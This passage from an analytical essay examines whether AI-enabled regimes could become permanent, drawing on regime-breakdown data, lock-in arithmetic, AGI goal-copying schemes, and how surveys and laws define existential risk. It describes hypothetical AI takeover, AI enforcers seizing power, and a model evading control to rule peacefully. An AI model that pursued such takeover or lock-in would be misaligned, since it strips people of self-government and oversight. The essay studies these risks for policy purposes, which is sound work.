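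Stalin's and Mao's regimes softened after their deaths because their successors were less committed. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping, who became China's leader after Mao died in 1976, in effect privatised farming. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running out of reliable veterans of the Stalin years, and it appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. Caplan believes the party could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the post.

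He denies that economic failure ended these regimes. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, leaders lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to see this firsthand. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and might fall so far behind that a rival could conquer it at little risk.

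A world government would escape this dilemma, because it would have no neighbours to envy or fear. A few equally stagnant tyrannies, like the three in Orwell's *1984*, might escape it too. Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never falls, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that this is guesswork, but the gap between the last two figures shows how much he thinks the fall of tyrannies depends on outside rivals.

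### How long regimes last

Three dictatorships are a very small sample. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) presents data on more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other political units from 1789 to 2016. It defines a regime as the formal or informal rules essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, so an ordinary election defeat does not end one. Regimes most often ended through coups or changes guided by the rulers themselves.

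Regimes were more likely to break down if they were poor, had slow or negative growth, or mixed democratic and autocratic features. Poverty was strongly related to popular uprisings in particular. These findings fit poorly with Caplan's view of economic failure, although terror may help a totalitarian regime survive hardship that would bring down an ordinary one. AI rule could be unusually durable if the same patterns held, since it might be rich, fast-growing and not democratic at all.

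The size of the dataset allows a crude estimate of how long regimes last. If all 197 units had existed for the whole period, they would have had about 45,000 years of government in total. Dividing that by 1,900 regimes gives an average of at most 24 years, which implies that roughly 4 per cent of regimes broke down each year.

The number of regimes in a dataset depends on what counts as the end of one. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, treat Iran from 1925 until the Shah fled in 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Where the two datasets overlap, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487. Regimes last nearly twice as long under Geddes and colleagues' stricter test, but their lifespans are still measured in decades.

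### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance *h* of falling every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *h*) to the power *n*. If *h* is 1 per cent, which is low by historical standards, the regime has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of falling of about 7 in 10 million, which is some 14,000 times lower than 1 per cent.

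| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per cent | 2 per cent | Practically none | Practically none |
| 1 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent | Practically none |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent | Practically none |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.99 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 50 per cent |

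A 1 per cent chance of overthrow each year makes overthrow almost certain within a thousand years. People in Greaves's escape hatch case have only a 1 per cent chance over all time. Spread evenly over a million years, that is about one in 100 million per year.

The fall of a regime may not restore self-government. According to Geddes and colleagues, about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. Suppose that only half of overthrows restored self-government, and that the rest brought in a new ruler who was just as secure. With a 1 per cent yearly chance of overthrow, the chance that self-government had not yet returned after a century would be 61 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if every overthrow restored it. After a thousand years it would be 0.7 per cent, so the risk of a new autocracy makes little difference in the very long run.

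A decline in the regime's yearly chance of falling makes much more difference. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for cases where rulers use each secure period in power to secure a longer one. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each. It would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, a total of 10,230 years.

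That regime would still fall eventually, because its 0.9 chance of surviving each decade, multiplied by itself enough times, approaches zero. But if its chance of failure halved each decade, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, it would have about an 81 per cent chance of never falling. More than half of its total risk of falling would come in the first decade. On this model, people who wanted to prevent a permanent regime would have to act very early, possibly before anyone could tell it would be permanent.

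### Copying goals instead of finding heirs

The case that AI could make a regime this durable comes mainly from *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022). It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and that institutions based on AGI could then competently pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The argument leaves open whether anyone would do this.

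MacAskill quotes a definition under which a feature of the future becomes locked in when people go from real uncertainty about how it will turn out to much less uncertainty. The feature can still change after that, and people may still have the power to change it. MacAskill thinks some of the most important cases involve rulers who could change course at any time but never will.

MacAskill illustrates how this could work with a single dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either puts this AGI in charge of the country or builds all military and police AI to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places, and from time to time reloads the original to check that the versions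 in use have kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution requires.

Such a regime would not need to find an heir as committed as its founder, which Stalin and Mao both failed to do. Digital copying also allows error correction. Suppose a stored copy has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted each year. A single copy would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years intact. With nine copies, the keepers could compare them every year and repair any that differed from the majority. They would lose the original only if at least five were corrupted in the same year. If the faults were independent, the chance would be about one in 8 trillion each year, or one in 8 million over a million years.

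Human rulers might also avoid succession by not dying. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind to a computer, or trains an AGI to imitate him closely, and then fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

### Loyal enforcers, designed subjects and no rivals

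About a third of autocratic leaders who lose office lose it in a coup, more than in any other way, according to research cited in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*. AI soldiers and police that never defected would prevent such coups. But if their makers failed to make them loyal, the AIs might take power themselves, and people would still lack self-government.

Changing beliefs have mattered at least as much as coups in ending totalitarian regimes. Caplan argues that better surveillance would not have made these regimes last much longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep a country afraid. The main threat, in his view, was secret sceptics inside the party. He speculates that brain scans, drugs or genetic screening might one day keep them out. With AGI, a regime could do without human officials.

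A dictatorship might also shape its subjects' preferences. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has designed, and thinks it would probably become possible to choose the preferences of human children too. The population would then sincerely support the dictatorship, and the dictator would not need to watch them. Rulers could do the same to themselves. A religious zealot, for instance, might choose to have a faith that no evidence could shake.

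Rulers with AI advisers would probably make fewer mistakes. People under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI adviser could report bad news without fear, and a superintelligent one could predict wars, famines and epidemics much better than a dictator's staff. New inventions could still weaken a regime, as photocopiers and fax machines helped to undermine Communist rule in Eastern Europe. MacAskill points out that such inventions would stop appearing if society eventually discovered nearly everything there was to discover.

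Rivals are harder to remove. In a footnote, Caplan reports Bostrom's suggestion that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the others. Caplan thinks this is highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent any country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. MacAskill replies, in effect, that AI could improve so fast that even a small lead would soon become decisive. Both could be right, depending on how fast AI improves. If the leader gained its advantage over several years, others would have time to copy it, but they might not if it took a few weeks.

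A regime may not need to rule the whole world to be permanent. If defence became much easier than attack and stayed that way, each regime could hold its own territory indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this could happen after people settle other star systems. He also suggests that two powers could bind themselves by a treaty that their AI systems enforced, once each could inspect the other's systems and verify what they would do. Self-governing countries might survive alongside tyrannies, but they could not free the people living under them.

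### How a lock-in could fail

Storing an AI system's goals exactly does not settle how they apply to new situations. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but judges now forbid punishments they once allowed. An AGI would need to keep learning to be a good guide to a world its makers had not imagined, but what it learned might change how it understood its goals. Checking the AGI against its original version would help only if that version could understand what its successors were doing.

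Rulers might also turn against each other. MacAskill's copies of Stalin would all have Stalin's suspicion and ambition, and each would know how dangerous the others were. Their experiences would diverge as soon as they were made, so a copy running the army might soon want different things from one running the police. A ruling group could let a neutral AI system settle disputes, but its members would first have to agree on what to put in that system, and those who didn't get their way would have reason to fight before it took control.

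The figures for nine copies depend on the faults being independent. Copies in nine countries protect against fire and war, but if the original has a hidden flaw, all nine have it too. An enemy who discovered a way to deceive one AI soldier could deceive every soldier of that type. Human armies are less reliable but more varied, so a single trick rarely works on everyone. A careful regime could use several designs, though it would then be harder to ensure that they all had exactly the same goals.

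Nobody has observed a lock-in of this kind, and no track record could establish one in advance. Being 95 per cent confident that a regime's yearly chance of falling is below 7 in 10 million would take about 4.3 million years of observed rule without a collapse. The regimes in Djuve and colleagues' data ruled for at most 45,000 years in total, with well over a thousand collapses. The case for lock-in must therefore rest on how the technology would work. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be humanity's most important century, admitted in his Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". He linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later wrote the longer paper with Finnveden and Shulman.

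This uncertainty makes a permanent regime more likely than the average yearly risk suggests. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument for lock-in is right and a particular regime will never fall. Otherwise, it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year. They should put its chance of lasting a thousand years at just over 20 per cent, because it will certainly last if the argument is right. Calculating from the average yearly chance of falling, 0.8 per cent, would give only 0.03 per cent. Over very long periods, the chance that a regime survives is almost the same as the chance that the lock-in argument is right about it.

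If recovery would restore nearly all of the future's value, this person should expect humanity to lose at most about a fifth of that value in a takeover. The takeover would not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition with an alpha of 0.5, but it would carry a 20 per cent risk of one.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, which would still leave much unsettled. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than extinction or AI takeover, such as concentration of power among humans.

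### Which of the five cases would last

Hostile AI rule looks the most likely to be permanent, because the rulers would not die, need human soldiers or care what people thought. The AI systems might fight one another, and people could perhaps take advantage of this, but most likely another AI system would take over.

A benevolent AI ruler would have similar technical advantages and face much less resistance. Caplan observes that authoritarian governments can allow their citizens contact with the outside world if they keep them reasonably prosperous, because comparisons with life abroad then do the government little damage. A benevolent AI ruler would be in an even better position. However, it might be willing to give power back. Historically, rulers have often guided the change to a new regime, and one that cared about people might do so if they came to want self-government badly enough.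 But if people could rely on it to step down whenever they asked, the arrangement would be much closer to revocable delegation.

In its first years, an AI-backed dictatorship could end as earlier dictatorships did, because the dictator is mortal, needs engineers he can trust and may quarrel with his allies. It becomes much harder to end once he has loyal AI enforcers, no foreign rivals, and either a very long life or an AGI that will carry on his policies. If he dies and the AGI goes on enforcing his wishes, the dictatorship has become a form of AI rule.

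Revocable delegation is the least likely to be permanent, since people can end it whenever they choose. Its main danger is that they gradually lose that ability and end up with nominal self-government.

### When nobody wants self-government back

Under nominal self-government, voters could still reverse the loss constitutionally by electing a parliament that took decisions away from the AI systems, as long as enough people still knew how to govern without them. But voters would also have to want this, and they might not after a few comfortable generations.

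People who never take back control from AI systems have not necessarily lost anything. If they understand what the systems do, have heard good arguments against relying on them and could take back control without too much hardship, they are choosing to leave things as they are. Their delegation is revocable even if they never want to revoke it, just as a country that re-elects the same party for forty years still has the power to remove it.

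People's contentment would be much weaker evidence of freedom if the AI systems had produced it. At the extreme, people designed to approve of their rulers would vote for them in every election, and their votes would reflect only what the designer wanted. The practical question is whether people could come to disapprove of their rulers if they had good reason to, and whether their disapproval would have any effect.

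It is harder to judge a society in which nobody manipulates anyone, but each generation finds the idea of governing itself a little stranger. A scandal or a serious failure might revive the wish for self-government, but by then people might lack the skills. Suppose this wish has a 10 per cent chance of reviving in each generation, and that when it does, people make their one serious attempt to take back control. Suppose the attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success in the first generation and 25 per cent in the second, and that the chance keeps halving with each generation after that. Their total chance of ever recovering self-government is then about 9 per cent, and over nine tenths of that chance falls within the first three generations.

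People would be more likely to recover self-government if some countries had kept it. Citizens of those countries would still know how to run a ministry or draft a law without AI, and people elsewhere could see what they were missing, much as Soviet officials did when they travelled abroad. If every country gave up self-government at about the same time, people might never see an alternative that could make them want it back.

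## What the definition changes in surveys, law and policy

Anyone who writes a survey question or a law about AI catastrophes has to choose what to count. Counting only deaths leaves out benevolent AI rule, however long it lasts, because it need not kill anybody. If the wording also mentions disempowerment, people can disagree about whether benevolent AI rule counts.

### Asking about disempowerment and asking about deaths

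The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Among other things, it asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 of them answered this version of the question. Their median answer was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

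AI Impacts introduced this wording in 2022 to check an older question about "extremely bad" outcomes, some of which might be much less bad than extinction. Its post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports median answers of 5 and 10 per cent to two versions of the new question, close to the older question's 5 per cent. AI Impacts therefore guesses that many answers to the older question were about something like human extinction. But the new wording also includes disempowerment, so the similar medians cannot show how much of either estimate is for extinction.

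The Forecasting Research Institute counted deaths instead. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the results were published in 2023. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humans within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 humans left. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among 29 AI experts and 0.38 per cent among 88 superforecasters. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12 and 2.13 per cent.

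Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* points out that reducing the human population below 5,000 would be very hard, because some people would probably survive in bunkers or on remote islands. Oddly, the tournament's threshold would also count it as extinction if a superintelligence kept 4,000 contented humans as pets, as in Minsky's remark, but would not count keeping eight billion that way as any kind of loss.

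Both sets of figures are dated, since the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 survey is three years old. AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, but conducted it in December 2024. A Hungarian press account, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives a median of 10 per cent for the same general question, twice the 2023 median, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers. Only about a tenth of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

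In a newer Forecasting Research Institute panel, reported in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. The institute's question in spring 2026 was about AI causing the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr.

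### Why the figures cannot be compared

Subtracting the tournament experts' 3 per cent for extinction from the AI researchers' 10 per cent for extinction or disempowerment does not show that researchers see a 7 per cent chance of disempowerment. Different people gave the two figures, in different years. The tournament's forecasts stop at 2100, while the AI Impacts question has no deadline. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that estimates with different endpoints or time horizons cannot be combined directly.

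The subtraction could fail even if the same people had answered both questions on the same day. Suppose three people put the chance of extinction at 0, 2 and 10 per cent, and the chance of disempowerment without extinction at 10, 3 and 0 per cent. Their totals are 10, 5 and 10 per cent, so the median total is 10 per cent. But the medians for extinction and disempowerment are 2 and 3 per cent, which add up to 5.

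Small changes in a question can also have large effects. In the December 2024 survey, the researchers' estimates implied an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why the answers are 56 years apart.

AI systems' answers differ too. When Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10 per cent. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of language models' forecasts puts the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. The deadline and method differ as well as the outcome, so the wording alone may not explain the gap. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people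 have written, including published surveys, so their agreement with the researchers' latest median is not independent support for it.

When Kauk asked the models for the most likely cause, 88 per cent of answers were loss of control over AI and almost none were malicious use, although that category included propaganda, censorship and surveillance. In a separate question about the next thirty years, around 70 per cent of the human respondents in the 2024 survey considered authoritarian control of populations a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. These figures measure concern, not probability, but they suggest that many researchers worry about something like AI-backed dictatorship. It is unclear whether they included it in their 10 per cent, because under a dictatorship some members of "the human species" still hold power.

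### What each question would count

Newer surveys word the political part of the definition differently. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the end of humanity. The survey defined this as extinction caused by advanced AI before 2050, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought it was low, and others thought nobody knew enough to estimate it. Few readers who saw only the phrase "the end of humanity" would guess that it might include a comfortable life under AI rule.

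*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to separate reporting. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks one at a time, over three rounds. They put the centralisation of power among the five that would do the most severe harm in the next five years. Under business as usual, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. With cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including the centralisation of power, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

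However, "catastrophic" in this study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, and damage to democracy can be repaired. A 10 per cent chance of such an outcome is alarming, but it does not imply that an existential catastrophe is equally likely.

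The table shows how the five test cases would fare. The entries for the tournament combine its two thresholds.

| Test case | AI Impacts question | Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Nordic survey | Study of 24 risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile AI rule | Yes, if permanent | Only if enough people die | Yes, if permanent and in place before 2050 | Yes, if it arrives by 2030 |
| Benevolent AI rule | Only if the respondent thinks it about as severe as extinction | No, unless very few people are left | Probably, if permanent | Yes, if the respondent sees it as damage to democracy |
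| Nominal self-government | As above, and only if voters could not take power back | No | Only if voters could not take power back | Probably, as damage to democracy |
| AI-backed dictatorship | Unclear, since some humans keep power | Only if enough people die | Unclear, since some humans keep control | Yes, as centralised power |
| Revocable delegation | No | No | No | No |

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey must decide for themselves whether benevolent AI rule counts as "similarly permanent and severe." A republican and someone who cares only about welfare could therefore agree on every forecast and still give different numbers.

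### Two public statements

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause large experiments and questioned whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports. The statement did not mention control. None of the five test cases is an extinction, so the statement does not apply to any of them unless AI rule later leads to extinction.

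The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, also organised by the Future of Life Institute, is much broader. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The introduction mentions extinction, disempowerment, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. Benevolent AI rule involves at least a loss of control, so it is among the outcomes the signatories wanted to prevent. The same is true of nominal self-government if AI systems in effect make the decisions.

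The two conditions for lifting the ban could conflict. People might strongly support a benevolent ruler that nobody could ever remove, but it would be hard to call that system controllable. On a natural reading, public support alone would not be enough to allow such a system.

The signatories of the 2025 statement include both Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. This is some evidence that a statement covering more than extinction can attract people with different politics. It is weak evidence that the signatories agree about self-government, since each could have signed because of a different item on the statement's list.

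### Laws that count casualties and money

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

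- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that escaped control and took over the government peacefully would meet the last condition but might not reach the threshold for casualties or property. If it also seized more than $1 billion in property, the definition might apply, but because of the property rather than the loss of self-government. Nominal self-government fits the definition even less well, since it can result from many lawful decisions without any single incident. Developers must also report certain safety incidents, but loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury.

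New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused either by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model doing something that would be a serious crime for a human. The state later amended the act to bring it closer to California's. Peaceful, benevolent AI rule and nominal self-government would fall outside the act's definition for much the same reasons.

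This does not show that either state considers self-government unimportant, since both have constitutions and election laws to protect it. It is also much easier for a company to test whether its model helps people make weapons than whether the model would weaken a parliament over twenty years. But election laws mostly protect the procedure of voting, which survives under nominal self-government.

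### European rules and an international report

The European Union's AI Act uses the wider term "systemic risk". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". Recital 110, in the act's introductory text, mentions harm to democratic processes and problems of control.

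Benevolent AI rule would probably qualify, because ending elections harms democratic processes even if people are content. Nominal self-government might qualify too, but if hundreds of public bodies had each handed over a few decisions, it would be hard to trace the harm to the capabilities of particular models. The definition has no minimum number of deaths and does not require permanence. One of the recital's examples, a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, is far from existential.

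A code of practice, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the act. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition fits benevolent AI rule well, since it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It fits nominal self-government only if officials cannot switch the system off, and it is unclear whether that includes cases where they could, but public services would collapse. Under an AI-backed dictatorship, the dictator can still direct the model, so that case would have to come under manipulation or the further risks that developers must look for, such as risks to democracy.

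The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, also treats loss of control as a distinct risk. It defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Rule by a benevolent AI would count if the AI answered to nobody. Because regaining control need not be impossible, the definition more easily includes nominal self-government, where people could take back power only by doing themselves great harm. An AI-backed dictatorship would not count, because somebody would be in control. The report has no legal force, so its definition has no effect unless governments act on it.

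### What speaks for a broad label

The main practical argument for counting permanent disempowerment as an existential risk is that people tend to prepare for what they measure. If a developer checks only whether its models could kill more than 50 people, that test gives it no reason to ask who can secretly give orders to the models it sells to the police. A ministry that tracks only estimates of extinction risk might approve a plan that lowers that risk by putting an AI system that no one can remove in charge.

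Deaths may also come too late to serve as a warning. A dictatorship could replace its soldiers with obedient AI systems without hurting anyone, and begin killing people only once nobody could resist. A definition based on a death threshold would not count the dangerous step of replacing the soldiers.

However, the broad label also directs attention to problems that are not neglected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics worry a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and violations of privacy. Brookings likewise argues that governments with limited resources should put more urgent problems first. A broad label might help with some of those problems, such as surveillance, because they could contribute to a permanent loss of self-government, but it would do little for someone wrongly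 refused a loan by a biased program.

### What speaks for a narrow one

Deaths are easier to count than lost influence. Harford recalls the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to tie a forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. Forecasters can't usefully test a prediction of human extinction by waiting for the outcome, but they can check predictions about smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard therefore includes forecasts of losses of at least a thousand lives or a billion pounds. If forecasters do well on these, people have some reason to trust their forecasts of larger disasters, though less reason the more those disasters differ from anything that has happened before.

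Political losses can be measured. A survey could ask how likely it is that, by 2040, at least three countries that now hold free elections will have given an AI system legal powers that no elected body can revoke. That question has a deadline and a clear test, but the question of whether the loss is permanent has neither, since such a system might last for five years or five million.

Governments could also abuse a broad definition of "existential risk." International human rights law lets them suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In February 1933, the German government used a fire at the parliament building as grounds to suspend civil liberties, supposedly to defend the state against communist violence. If "existential risk" included every threat to self-government, a president might call an opponent's AI-written campaign an existential threat and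 postpone the election.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* makes a related argument against using any estimate of existential risk from AI in policy. It appeals to the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument seems even stronger if the estimate also depends on a contested view about how bad benevolent AI rule would be.

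These worries justify caution, but a narrow definition does not remove them. A government could also exaggerate the chance of extinction to justify emergency powers, and extinction is more frightening than the loss of self-government. Protecting self-government doesn't require a controversial theory about the value of the far future. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, and its drafters didn't have to call the end of democracy an existential catastrophe to adopt that rule.

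### Reporting the outcomes separately

A third option is to report extinction, permanent disempowerment and lesser political harms as separate outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki already separate the first two. They point out that the number of deaths alone cannot measure severity, because the survivors of a disaster that killed billions might rebuild.

Separate figures for extinction and disempowerment would show when a policy lowers one risk but raises the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful global regulator would lower the chance of extinction from 5 to 2 per cent but raise the chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction from 3 to 8 per cent. Someone who counted only extinction would approve of the regulator, but someone who added the two risks together would object because the total rises from 8 to 10 per cent. Since the regulator cuts the risk of extinction by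 3 percentage points and increases the risk of disempowerment by 5, it is worth having only if disempowerment is less than 60 per cent as bad as extinction, other things being equal.

The figures can be added only if the outcomes do not overlap. Extinction also ends human influence, so a survey should ask about disempowerment only in cases where people survive. It should also separate rule by AI systems from rule by a few humans, a distinction the AI Impacts question leaves unclear. It also needs a minimum severity for lesser political harms, so that not every election scandal counts. For example, it could count only cases where a country loses the ability to replace its government for at least ten years. The survey would have to compare this with today's situation, since billions of people already cannot vote their rulers out.

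Splitting a question can change the answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely a death was to have a natural cause, and the average answer was 58 per cent. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73 per cent. Separate questions about AI might likewise inflate the total. Researchers could check for this by giving half the respondents a single combined question and comparing the results.

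These problems are manageable, and reporting separate survey figures seems clearly better than reporting a single one, because people who disagree about the meaning of "existential" could use the same results. Journalists might still quote only the largest number, but they would at least have to say what it measured.

The case is less clear in law, where each category of risk needs a corresponding duty. A risk of mass death might justify immediately stopping a model's release. For a gradual loss of self-government, suitable duties might include disclosing who can change a government AI system's instructions, keeping staff who can do its work, and regularly testing whether officials can run services without it. None of these duties requires proof that the loss would be permanent or gives a government emergency powers.
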